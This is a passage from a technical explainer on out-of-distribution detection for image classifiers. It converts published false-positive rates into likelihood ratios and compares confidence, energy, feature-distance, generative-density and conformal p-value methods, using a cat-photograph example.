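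Li and colleagues measured this rate for 14 networks that classify ImageNet pictures. They took OOD images from ImageNet-OOD, Textures (photographs of patterned surfaces) and iNaturalist (wildlife photographs). On average across the networks and collections, the confidence threshold accepted 66.5% of the OOD images. Passing the threshold therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.665, or 1.43, which raises a prior of 50% to 58.8% and a prior of 90% to 92.8%.

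*RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) reports rates for smaller classification tasks as a baseline for its own detector. It uses a standard benchmark that divides OOD collections by whether they resemble the training images. For CIFAR-10, the similar collections are CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, and the dissimilar ones contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places. The table converts the paper's rates for confidence and includes the ImageNet average for comparison.

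| Training images | OOD images | FPR95 | Likelihood ratio for passing | From a 50% prior | From a 90% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Average of three collections | 66.5% | 1.43 | 58.8% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 48.2% | 1.97 | 66.4% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dissimilar | 31.7% | 2.99 | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 54.8% | 1.73 | 63.4% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Dissimilar | 58.7% | 1.62 | 61.8% | 93.6% |
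| ImageNet-200 (200 classes) | Similar | 54.8% | 1.73 | 63.4% | 94.0% |
| ImageNet-200 (200 classes) | Dissimilar | 35.4% | 2.68 | 72.8% | 96.0% |

These ratios all favour membership, but only slightly. Someone who was undecided before seeing that an image passed should still be fairly unsure afterwards.

The ratio also depends on the network. ResNet-18, the smallest network in the ImageNet tests, accepted 83.2% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, which gives a ratio of 1.14. The largest, pre-trained on images from across the internet, accepted 56.2%, which gives 1.69. The ratio changes even when the same network is retrained. Denipitiyage and colleagues averaged three training runs, and the acceptance rate for the collections similar to CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points. One standard deviation either way changes the ratio from 1.97 to about 1.8 or 2.1.

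People cannot reliably guess the ratio from how different the images look. The network trained on CIFAR-100 accepted more images from the dissimilar collections than from the similar ones. Yang and colleagues did find that groups of more distant images were generally easier to detect. They divided ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups by distance from the nearest ImageNet image, measured using the features of a network that had not been trained on ImageNet.

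Failing the confidence threshold is stronger evidence than passing it. Only 5% of in-distribution images fail, compared with 33.5% of OOD images in the ImageNet tests, so the likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.15. If the prior probability that an image is in-distribution is 90%, failing lowers it to 57%, while passing raises it by less than three percentage points.

### A confidence of exactly 0.98

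The published ratios apply when we know only that an image passed the threshold, which is often far below 0.98. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) compares two ImageNet networks that both accept 95% of members at a confidence threshold of 0.38. Images with confidences of 0.40 and 0.98 would both pass, but the right ratio for each may be very different.

Someone who knows the exact confidence score should use it. Few images score exactly 0.98, so this requires comparing the score densities of members and other images near 0.98. Each density is the share of the group that falls in a narrow band around 0.98, divided by the width of the band. The width is the same for both groups, so the ratio of the densities equals the ratio of the shares. The next table uses invented shares, chosen so that 95% of members and 66.5% of other images score above 0.38, as in the ImageNet average.

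| Confidence | Share of members | Share of other images | Likelihood ratio | From a 90% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.38 | 5% | 33.5% | 0.15 | 57% |
| 0.38 to 0.97 | 23% | 40.5% | 0.57 | 84% |
| 0.97 to 0.99 | 8% | 10% | 0.80 | 88% |
| Above 0.99 | 64% | 16% | 4.0 | 97% |

In this example, passing the threshold favours membership by a factor of 1.43, and a score of at least 0.97 favours it by 72/26, or about 2.8. But a score of 0.98 is slight evidence against membership. The wider ranges favour membership because they include scores above 0.99, where most members fall. With a less confident network, 0.98 could lie in the range where members dominate, so the strength and direction of the evidence from a given score depend on the network.

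The ROC curve plots the share of in-distribution images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the confidence threshold changes. Its slope at any threshold is the likelihood ratio at that confidence. AUROC is the area under the whole curve, so two detectors can have the same AUROC but different likelihood ratios at a confidence of 0.98.

Estimating the ratio for a narrow band takes many images. Suppose an operator tests 1,000 members and 1,000 other images, and 80 of the members and 100 of the others fall in the band. The estimated ratio is 0.80, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.06. Because that interval includes 1, the operator could not tell whether a confidence value in the band is evidence for or against membership. With 10,000 images in each group and the same proportions, the interval narrows to about 0.73 to 0.87.

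### Where high confidence carries no weight

The ratio is 1 at every value if both groups have the same distribution of confidence. This is nearly true of the striped textures mentioned earlier (the "Striped" category of Textures). Li and colleagues found that confidence separated them from ImageNet pictures barely better than chance. If the alternative source is striped surfaces, a confidence of 0.98 leaves the prior almost unchanged.

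A recent agricultural test produced similar results with more ordinary pictures. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 to classify photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The model's accuracy, averaged over the five classes, was 93.4%. Shah then gave it photographs of cars, textures and flowers.

| OOD images | FPR95 | Likelihood ratio for passing | AUROC |
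|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 100% | 0.95 | 0.482 |
| Textures | 94.2% | 1.01 | 0.775 |
| Flowers | 100% | 0.95 | 0.415 |

Passing the threshold is almost no evidence of whether an image shows a leaf or one of these other things. For cars and flowers, passing is very slight evidence against membership, because a few leaves fail and practically no cars or flowers do. An AUROC below 0.5 means the other images tend to get higher confidence than the leaves. For textures, however, the AUROC of 0.775 would be impossible if the likelihood ratio were 1 at every confidence level, so some higher confidence values must favour leaves over textures.

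Shah's text gives an AUROC of 0.58 for flowers, but the results table gives 0.415. The two values add up to almost 1, as they would if one calculation had reversed the sign of the score, and that mistake could also have affected the FPR95. With either value, confidence separates leaves from flowers poorly. The study covers one small network and one division of the data, so it shows that a ratio near 1 can occur in practice, but not how often.

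The softmax output caused part of the problem. Shah trained another version with a separate yes-or-no output for each class instead of softmax, still without any OOD images. With the highest output as the score, this version accepted 74.5% of the flowers and 90.4% of the cars. The ratios rise to 1.28 and 1.05, still well below those for CIFAR-10.

### Members with low confidence

The rates for members can also mislead, because they average over very different pictures. As noted in the first section, networks are less certain about ImageNet pictures that show objects of several classes. If a picture shows a cat next to a laptop, a good classifier may split the probability between the two and give neither a high value.

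Li and colleagues used human annotations from an earlier project to find pictures from the training distribution that contain several familiar objects, and compared them with pictures of new things from ImageNet-OOD. The AUROC for confidence and related scores was only about 0.6, which means a picture with several familiar objects had about a 60% chance of scoring higher than a picture of something new.

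Low confidence on a crowded photograph is therefore weaker evidence against membership than the overall ratio of 0.15 suggests. A photograph that shows several listed objects should be compared with members that also show several. A photograph of a single cat should be compared with single-object members, which reach high confidence more often than members in general.

### Familiar classes hidden in the test sets

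The published rates also depend on whether the images in the OOD test sets are actually OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues define an image as OOD if it shows nothing from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, not even in the background. They inspected 400 random pictures from each commonly used test set and left out unclear cases. By this definition, 59.5% of the pictures from Places, a collection of scenes, were in-distribution, as were 57.0% from Species, a collection of plants, animals and fungi. The figure was 25.6% for Textures and 2.5% for a set of iNaturalist plants.

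Some of these pictures came from categories that overlap with an ImageNet class, such as "hayfield" with "hay". Others happened to contain an object from an ImageNet class, such as a plate in a picture labelled "table knife". A network that confidently recognises the plate is correct, but the usual scoring counts this as wrongly accepting an out-of-distribution image.

The usual scoring can penalise a better network. In one picture of a flying fox, a large network correctly labelled the oranges in the background with high confidence, while ResNet-50 wrongly labelled the image "squirrel monkey" with low confidence. The scoring counts the first answer as an error and the second as a successful detection.

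The distortion can be calculated from the share c of test pictures that show familiar classes. If a network accepts a share a of those pictures and a share b of the rest, the measured rate is ca + (1 − c)b. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the networks accepted on average about 60% of Textures, which gives a ratio of 1.58. Suppose that 25.6% of those pictures show familiar classes and that the networks accept 95% of them, as they do with members. The rate for the remaining pictures is then 48%, and the ratio rises to 1.96. If the familiar objects are small or partly hidden, the networks will accept fewer of them, which makes the correction smaller.

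When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such pictures from four test sets, the share of images wrongly accepted fell, in some cases by more than half. But confidence is still not a strong detector on cleaned test sets. They also tested 26 networks on NINCO, a set they assembled of 5,879 individually checked pictures in 64 new classes. Depending on the network, a confidence threshold wrongly accepted between 47.2% and 78.8% of the pictures, averaged over the classes, which corresponds to ratios between 2.01 and 1.21.

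Their inspection also showed that many pictures in the "Striped" category contain zebras, and "zebra" is an ImageNet class. Some of the high confidence that Li and colleagues found for that category may therefore come from correctly recognizing zebras.

### The same classes from another source

Removing the zebra photographs from Textures is right if the alternative source is supposed to supply only new classes. But those photographs came from a source other than ImageNet, so anyone asking about origin may want to keep them in the comparison. The cat photograph raises the same issue, because the most likely alternative is another source of cat photographs. The published rates for new classes do not measure how well confidence distinguishes between cat photographs from two sources.

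Hendrycks and Gimpel ran some tests of this kind on text, changing the source while keeping the labels broadly the same. One network, trained on *The Wall Street Journal*, identified each word's part of speech. Its confidence separated newspaper text from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80, but from weblogs with only 0.61, and its mean confidence on the weblogs was 93%. Another network classified amateur film reviews as positive or negative, and its confidence separated them from short extracts by professional critics with an AUROC of 0.94. So even when the labels stay broadly the same, how well confidence detects a change of source can vary widely.

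For the cat photograph, an operator could compare the photo-sharing site and the veterinary clinic from the first section. Suppose 90 of 1,000 cat photographs from the site receive a confidence between 0.97 and 0.99, and 80 of 1,000 from the clinic do. The ratio is 1.13, which raises a 90% prior probability that the photograph came from the site to 91%.

The presence of a cat is also evidence, and it may be stronger evidence than the confidence. If 5% of the pictures on the site show cats but 50% of the clinic's pictures do, seeing a cat has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. This lowers the probability that the picture came from the site from a prior of 90% to 47%, and the confidence then raises it to 50%. Multiplying the two ratios doesn't count any evidence twice, because the ratio for confidence compares only the site's cat pictures with the clinic's cat pictures.

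## Choosing a second score and knowing what it measures

A second score can add evidence about an image's origin only if it measures something that confidence misses. Most detectors compute this score from the classifier's logits or features, while others train a separate model. Each kind of score measures something different and can be high for a genuine cat photograph for a different reason. In the formulas below, ℓ_k is the logit of class k and z is the feature vector.

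### The level of the logits

The simplest alternative to confidence is the maximum logit, with −max ℓ_k as the OOD score. It measures how strongly the network responds to its best class, without comparing that response with the others. The energy score measures the combined response to all the known classes:

E(x) = −log Σ_k e^(ℓ_k)

*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives a more general version of the energy, −T log Σ_k e^(ℓ_k/T), where T is a temperature. At T = 1, the energy is the negative logarithm of the softmax denominator.

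*ETran* (2023) derives that the logarithm of the confidence equals the maximum logit plus the energy. For the photograph with logits of 6, 2 and 0, the energy is −6.02, so the logarithm of the confidence is 6 − 6.02 = −0.02, which gives a confidence of 0.98. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the maximum logit and the energy but leaves the confidence unchanged.

The same equation shows that the maximum logit and the energy are nearly the same score for a confident image. At a confidence of 0.98, apart from their opposite signs, they differ by only 0.02. If both detectors flag such an image, the second flag therefore adds little evidence.

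A faint or partly hidden cat can score high on both. Suppose a clear cat photograph has logits of 15, 5 and 0, and a dim one has a feature vector that points the same way but is 0.4 times as long. If the last layer adds no constants, the dim photograph's logits are 6, 2 and 0. Confidence falls only from 0.99995 to 0.98, but the maximum logit falls from 15 to 6.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) illustrates the advantage of energy with two images, one from the training distribution and one from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. Their confidences were almost equal, at 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. On larger tests, the advantage over confidence depends on the images. Li and colleagues compared the maximum logit with confidence on ResNet-50, a standard network, setting each threshold to accept 95% of ImageNet images. The maximum logit wrongly accepted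 fewer Textures images than confidence did (54.4% against 66.2%) but more ImageNet-OOD images (80.4% against 77.4%). With the largest network they tested, it accepted fewer ImageNet-OOD images too (44.8% against 56.2%).

Energy need not reflect the density of the training source, though some researchers interpret it as a measure of density. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treats the exponential of each logit as proportional to the joint density p(x, y). Summing over the classes then gives p(x) up to a constant factor, so ranking images by energy ranks them by p(x). The algebra is correct, but the logits define this p(x), and ordinary training fits only the differences between logits, as the one-dimensional example showed.

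### Distance in feature space

One common feature score is the Mahalanobis distance. A developer computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the training features vary around their class means. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of that variation:

min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.2 among the training images. A photograph 2 units from the cat mean along the first feature scores (2/2)² = 1, while one 2 units away along the second feature scores (2/0.2)² = 100. A real cat photograph can therefore score high if the cat differs from other cats in a feature that hardly varies among them, as a hairless cat might. If the last layer gives that feature little weight, the logits barely change and the classifier remains confident.

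The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from z to the k-th closest training feature vector. It makes no assumption about the shape of each class, and it is low when the training set contains at least k images with similar features. The choice of k matters for rare members of a class. For example, if the training set contains ten images of LaPerm cats, their features might form a tight group away from the other cats. With k = 5, a new LaPerm image scores low because at least five of the ten are close to it. With k = 50, it scores high because its fiftieth neighbour is an ordinary cat outside the group.

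Both distances can also miss images from new classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. The network's features for dogs were almost the same as those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

Li and colleagues then estimated how much better a feature score could do. For four networks trained on ImageNet, and with three collections of OOD images, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of members from those of OOD images, and tested it on new examples of both. Although the classifier had trained on OOD images, which an ordinary detector never sees in advance, it could not fully separate the two groups on the harder collections. They call the remaining error irreducible for any feature score. This is slightly too strong,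 because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate more images.

The Mahalanobis distance fell well short of the linear classifier, mainly because it includes many feature directions that don't help with the task. To show this, the researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most, to the features of members and OOD images together. They kept the best 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the highest AUROC. This raised the distance's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

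However, the useful directions differed between OOD collections. With one network, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that collection but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist considerably worse. A developer who has images from the suspected source can tune a distance score for that source, but shouldn't expect the tuned score to work for others.

### Combining logits and features

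*ViM* (2022) adds an extra logit that represents distance from the training features. The method first shifts the features so that the logits need no constant term, then finds the principal subspace, the directions that hold most of the variation among training features. The residual r is the part of an image's feature vector that lies outside this subspace. Its length, multiplied by a constant α, becomes the extra logit, and the score is the extra logit's share of the softmax:

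e^(α‖r‖) / (Σ_k e^(ℓ_k) + e^(α‖r‖))

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) defines α as the average maximum logit of members divided by their average residual length. The score's log-odds are α‖r‖ + E(x), so the method adds a feature score, α‖r‖, to the energy, E(x).

This sum measures how large the residual is relative to the response to known classes, so either a large residual or low logits can cause a flag. Suppose members have an average maximum logit of 15 and an average residual of length 5, so α = 3. A member with an average maximum logit and an average residual scores about 0.5. The dim cat photograph, with logits of 6, 2 and 0, scores 0.95 even if its residual is only 3, well below average. An operator who sees only the combined score may conclude that the photograph's features are strange when only its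 logits are low.

Li and colleagues found that ViM did not consistently outperform either the Mahalanobis distance or confidence. They also tried a simpler combination, adding the distance and confidence scores after putting them on the same scale. This helped some networks recognise Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Adding scores helps when they fail on different images, but not when the features overlap.

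### Features from broader or narrower training

Training on more varied data could give a network features that it does not need to tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues concede that extensive pre-training over many classes generally improves detection. But they found that even with the largest version of DINOv2, a network pre-trained on images from across the internet, the linear classifier trained on both ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD fell more than 5% short of a perfect AUROC. For all twelve networks in this comparison, the best of six ordinary scores did worse than the linear classifier.

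Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, are more optimistic. They did no further training on the pre-trained networks and used no class labels. One of their detectors fits a single mean and covariance to all the members' features and computes the Mahalanobis distance from that mean. The other trains a small diffusion model, a kind of generative model, on the same features.

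In 59 pairings of a network with an image or text task, both detectors generally improved as the networks did. With weaker networks, the better detector varied from task to task, but with the strongest the difference was negligible, so an operator with a strong pre-trained network has reason to prefer the simpler distance. The diffusion detector separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.943, using a frozen version of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor. That result is consistent with the limit that Li and colleagues found, since an AUROC of 0.943 also leaves more than 5% error, though on a different task.

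Narrow training has the opposite effect. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers trained on images from a single visual setting, such as microscope slides or satellite pictures. The properties that all these images share do not help tell the classes apart, so training does not push the network to represent them. In six of eight collections, the features varied along roughly as many directions as there were classes, although each feature vector contained 2,048 numbers.

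Yang and his co-authors prove that Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour, energy and confidence scores all lose sensitivity to a change of setting when members and OOD images both vary little outside these few directions. In practice, at a threshold that accepted 95% of members, some classifiers also accepted more than half of extremely different images. Some information remained outside the main directions, where OOD images had larger feature components than members in 28 of 30 tests on the six collections. With the three distance-based scores, training the classifier to imitate part of DINOv2's features reduced the share of wrongly accepted images from other settings by 11 to 13 percentage points.

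DINOv2, used without a classifier, accepted only 1.09% of images from other settings but 81.21% of images of new classes within the same setting. A frozen general network may therefore detect that a satellite picture doesn't belong among microscope slides but miss an unfamiliar kind of tissue. Distinguishing cat photographs from two websites may be closer to the harder tissue case.

A network trained to classify cat breeds from one site's photographs may have discarded whatever distinguishes those photographs from a clinic's, so a low out-of-distribution (OOD) score computed from its features would be weak evidence that an image came from the training distribution. Features from a separate frozen network are a better starting point. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single setting gradually brought the problem back, so fine-tuning the separate network on the site's photographs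 could undo the benefit.

### Matching pictures with descriptions

A vision-language model computes vectors for both images and sentences, and is trained so that the vectors of an image and its caption point in similar directions. A detector can use it to compare an image with a description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat". One version of the OOD score is −max_c cos(z, u_c), where z is the image's vector and u_c is the vector for class c's description. A high score means that even the closest description matches the image poorly. A photo of a cat asleep in a laundry basket could score high because most of the image shows laundry.

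Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, prove a limit on this score when OOD images resemble members. Let m be the members' average best cosine, and suppose that the average for OOD images is lower by at most η. If the detector accepts every image with a cosine of at least t, and t is below m − η, then:

- it accepts at least (m − t)/(1 − t) of the members
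- it accepts at least (m − η − t)/(1 − t) of the OOD images

With m = 0.9, η = 0.05 and t = 0.5, the theorem guarantees that the detector accepts at least 80% of members and 70% of OOD images. Sekeh and Wisell conclude that a detector cannot reliably reject such images. With m = 0.30, η = 0.02 and t = 0.20, however, the guaranteed minimums are only 12.5% of members and 10% of OOD images, and the actual shares could be much further apart.

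The theorem also doesn't cover thresholds between the two averages. If every member had a cosine of 0.30 and every OOD image 0.28, a threshold of 0.29 would separate them perfectly. A small difference between averages makes separation hard only if the values within each group vary enough to overlap. Such overlap is likely for cat photographs from two sources, because the description "a photo of a cat" fits both.

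### Disagreement and sensitivity

Several networks trained on the same data can provide another score. A developer averages their predictions, computes the entropy of that average, and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. The result is high when each network is confident but they predict different classes, so it measures how much the training data leaves the label undetermined. A photograph of a rare breed might score high because each network learned a different rule for it.

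Li and colleagues object that with enough training images the networks would agree on every input, including OOD images. They tested this with an approximation that represents uncertainty about the weights of a network's last layer, using airplanes, dogs and trucks as the classes. Detection got worse as the training data grew.

An informal proposal posted online requires only a network's weights and no training images. It makes a small change δ to an image and compares an internal vector h before and after:

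cos(h(x), h(x + δ))

A cosine near 1 means that the vector hardly moved, which, under the proposal, is a sign that the image is unfamiliar. The reasoning is that a network discards information irrelevant to its task, so it should represent unfamiliar kinds of images in less detail and respond less to changes in them. The demonstration used four pictures to compare camera photographs with ones that someone had drawn over in an image editor. One reader found the differences small.

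The same reader also objected that a network may respond strongly to changes in some parts of a single distribution and weakly in others. The flagged cat photograph could be an example. A network that gives all cats one label does not need to respond to many of the differences between them, so an easily recognised cat may produce a vector that barely changes. The network may be more sensitive to an image on the border between "cat" and "dog". The score could therefore make some confidently classified members of the distribution look unfamiliar, and four pictures are far too few to show how often this happens.

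### Density under a generative model

Generative models learn the distribution of images, p(x), without class labels. A natural OOD score is −log p(x), which measures how little density the model places on an image's exact pixel values. Researchers had proposed rejecting low-density images by 1994, long before neural networks could model photographs well.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that modern generative models often assigned higher density to images from another dataset than to images from the one they were trained on. One of the models was Glow, which computes exact densities, trained on CIFAR-10. In bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher density, new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and SVHN images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image contains 3,072 numbers, so a difference of 1.075 bits per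 number means that Glow assigned a typical SVHN image about 2^3300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

A Glow model trained on clothing also assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing, and two other kinds of generative model had the same problem. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10, so the effect was not symmetric. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues explain the difference in likelihood between the two collections by their average colours and variances and the curvature of the model's density. Images with little variation can have a very high density under the model even if the training source never produces them.

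A photograph of a long-haired cat on a patterned carpet could have a low density simply because it contains a lot of fine detail. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, note that models like Glow tend to capture relations between neighbouring pixels more than the content of an image. This makes new classes harder to detect, but it may help detect cat photographs from another source, because cameras and image processing leave traces in fine detail.

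Viviers and his co-authors designed a detector around this idea. It splits an image into a blurred version and the remaining fine detail, then models the probability of the detail given the blurred version. The cat's outline mostly remains in the blurred version, so the score depends mainly on whether the noise and texture are normal for that content. They report that it accurately detects artificially degraded copies of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures. They didn't show that it could distinguish between images from two ordinary cameras. A genuine photograph taken in unusually poor light could also score high.

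### Why density is not the ratio

Even a perfect density model doesn't measure membership. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image is OOD are proportional to p(x|OOD)/p(x), and a generative model trained on members estimates only the denominator. In the previous section's example from Li and colleagues, where members centre on 0 and OOD values on 2, the perfect member density ranks values by their distance from 0 and gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model that places the members' mean at a very large negative number gives an AUROC of 0.921. It ranks smaller values as more member-like, which is the best possible ranking here because p(x|OOD)/p(x) rises steadily with x.

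Li and colleagues found similar conflicts in real models. They fitted the model that underlies the Mahalanobis distance, a normal distribution for each class, to ResNet-50's features. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike, the model described members less well, but its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. They also trained versions of RealNVP, another model with exact densities, on celebrity faces and tested how well they detected CIFAR-10 images. The versions that gave new faces the lowest likelihood were poor detectors. Detection improved as that likelihood rose, but beyond some point it got worse.

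Newer generative models still have this problem. Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, which was trained to generate ImageNet pictures by removing noise. They scored each image by the model's denoising error, which approximates a bound on −log p(x). This score detected iNaturalist pictures reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. The model could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately, although it was never trained on that collection. A model that has learned to restore photographs in general may also restore photographs from other collections.

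### Density depends on the coordinates

Density is probability per unit of volume, and the volume depends on how someone represents the image. If an invertible function f converts x into another representation, the density becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |∂f/∂x|

where |∂f/∂x| is the factor by which f locally stretches volume. Suppose a pixel's brightness is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. Storing the square of the brightness changes the density to 5 at a brightness of 0.1 and 0.56 at 0.9. The dark pixel is now nine times as dense as the bright one, although the new file contains exactly the same information.

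*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proves that, under mild conditions, one can choose nearly any positive score for each image and find an invertible representation in which the image's density equals that score. In two or more dimensions, one can even swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Knowing the true density is therefore not enough to identify unusual images unless there is a reason to prefer one representation.

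Le Lan and Dinh point out that cameras and image processing already transform brightness and colour in ways chosen for other purposes, so even pixels, an obvious choice of representation, depend on earlier choices. They accept that people rarely manipulate a representation deliberately to mislead a detector. Relabelling the discrete values in an image file does not change their probabilities, but dividing brightness into finer or coarser steps does. The theorems therefore show that density does not automatically measure how strange an image is, but not that it must fail in any particular representation.

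### Typical images and the densest image

The densest point of a distribution can also be very unlike a typical draw from it. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, about e^1536 times higher than at a typical draw. Yet almost all draws lie about 55 (the square root of 3,072) from the centre, because there is so much more volume at that distance than near the centre.

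A typicality score therefore compares an image's density with the usual density of members:

|−log p(x) − H|

Here H is the entropy, the average of −log p(x) among members. The score is high for images whose density is unusually low or unusually high. On average, it would flag the house numbers to which Glow assigned too high a density. It could also flag a genuine photograph of a white cat against a white wall, which is unusually easy to model because it has little detail.

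Barkley and colleagues use a local version of typicality in their diffusion detector. This measure divides the squared slope of the log density at a point by a measure of the density's curvature there. For a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, the ratio equals ‖z‖²/d, which is near 1 for typical draws and 0 at the centre. The detector gives a high score to ratios that are rare among members. Viviers and colleagues combine density and typicality in one score, so that each can detect images that the other misses.

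A typicality test still requires choosing which property to test. Li and colleagues compare two properties of a draw from a high-dimensional standard normal distribution, its length and the average of its coordinates. A point at the centre has an atypical length but a typical average of 0. A point whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 has a typical length, but its average is 55 standard deviations from 0. Le Lan and Dinh show that typicality based on density depends on how the data are represented, just as density does.

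Even sensible categories can be too fine for the task. Li and colleagues imagine a training source with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, and so are the breeds within each species, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that tracks breeds will rate dogs as less likely than cats, which doesn't help detect other animals. A model that tracks only "dog" and "cat" would suit that task better, but it wouldn't help detect a change in the mix of breeds.

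### Estimating the ratio directly

Le Lan and Dinh recommend using the ratio of two densities, one for members and one for a background distribution of other images. Changing the representation multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. This approach requires choosing a background distribution, as any likelihood ratio does.

For the cat photograph, an operator could train a classifier on equal numbers of cat photographs from the photo-sharing site and the veterinary clinic. If the classifier is well calibrated and gives a photograph an 80% probability of coming from the clinic, the likelihood ratio for the clinic over the site is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The classifier could reasonably use frozen features from a broad network as input, perhaps with measures of fine detail.

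This score measures which of two named sources better explains a picture, and it can be wrong about pictures from a third source. It can also rely on accidental differences. If the clinic saves its files at a lower quality, the classifier may learn to recognise compression, which is useful evidence until someone re-saves a picture from the site at a similar quality. A photograph from the site could also score high because its owner took it on the clinic's examination table.

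## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

A common threshold for the OOD score accepts 95% of members, so even a good detector flags the other 5%. If it checks 9,900 members, it flags about 495 of them. The cat photograph may be one of these, so its flag needs no special explanation. The operator can learn more by checking how the photograph's score ranks among the scores of known members.

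### Ranking the photograph against held-out members

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that converts any OOD score into a conformal p-value, which is a rank expressed as a fraction:

1. Set aside some members that played no part in training the classifier or the detector. These images are the calibration set.
2. Compute the OOD score of each calibration image and of the new image.
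3. Count the calibration images that score at least as high as the new one.
4. Add 1 to this count and divide by the number of calibration images plus 1.

The calibration images must not have been used to train the networks. A network often fits its training images more closely than other images from the same source, so the training images may get unusually low OOD scores. Any new image from that source would then look out-of-distribution by comparison.

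Suppose the operator holds out 999 images, and 11 of them score at least as high as the cat photograph. The photograph's p-value is (1 + 11)/(999 + 1) = 0.012. The added 1 in the numerator stands for the photograph itself. If the photograph is a member, all 1,000 scores come from the same process, so it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 (ignoring ties), and its chance of ranking in the top 12 is 12 in 1,000.

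This argument works for any detector and any distribution of scores, but it requires new members to come from the same process as the calibration images. If the photo-sharing site's users have bought newer phones since the operator collected the calibration set, their new photographs may get low p-values too often.

Whether this photograph is flagged depends on the threshold. Its p-value is low enough to be flagged at 0.05 but not at 0.01.

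### What a p-value of 0.012 means

About 1.2% of members would score as high as the cat photograph. Among 9,900 members, that is about 119 images.

This does not mean that the photograph has a 1.2% chance of being a member, because the calculation doesn't account for how common OOD images are or how often they get similar scores.

The 1.2% is also an average over all members, and the rate for a particular kind of member can be very different. A detector could flag every cat of a rare breed, such as the LaPerm, and its overall false-alarm rate would barely change.

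### How many flagged images are members

The share of flagged images that are members depends heavily on the proportion of incoming images that are OOD. Suppose a detector flags 5% of members and 40% of OOD images. The table shows the results for 10,000 images if 1% or 50% are OOD.

| | 1% OOD | 50% OOD |
|---|---|---|
| OOD images flagged | 40 of 100 | 2,000 of 5,000 |
| Members flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 250 of 5,000 |
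| Share of flagged images that are members | 93% | 11% |
| Share of unflagged images that are OOD | 0.6% | 39% |

Both columns use the same detector and threshold. A flag is eight times as likely for an OOD image as for a member (a likelihood ratio of 8 against membership). But in the first column, members outnumber OOD images 99 to 1 overall, so they still outnumber them about 12 to 1 among the flagged images.

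An operator who wants to limit the share of members among the flagged images can use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. For a target of 10% and a stream of 10,000 images, the procedure finds the largest k such that at least k images have p-values of k/100,000 or less, and flags those images. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values, the expected share of members among the flagged images, averaged over calibration sets, stays within the target.

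With 1% OOD images, this procedure would normally flag nothing. The smallest possible p-value with 999 calibration images is 0.001, and at least 100 images would need this value for any to be flagged. About ten members would have it by chance, so about 90 of the 100 OOD images would have to outscore the whole calibration set. The detector catches only 40 of them even at the much looser threshold of 0.05. With 99,999 calibration images, the procedure could flag a single image that outscored them all.

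The requirement is easier to meet if half the stream is OOD. About 50 members would have p-values of 0.01 or less, so about 950 of the 5,000 OOD images would need such values to bring the total to 1,000. The procedure could then flag every image with a p-value up to 0.01.

Bates and colleagues tried the procedure on seven tabular datasets, such as credit card transactions, in which 10% of the test items were outliers. They set a target of 20% for the share of flagged items that were ordinary, and the average share never exceeded 20.2%. But the share of outliers that the procedure found ranged from practically none to 98%, depending on the dataset.

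### Why passing does not establish membership

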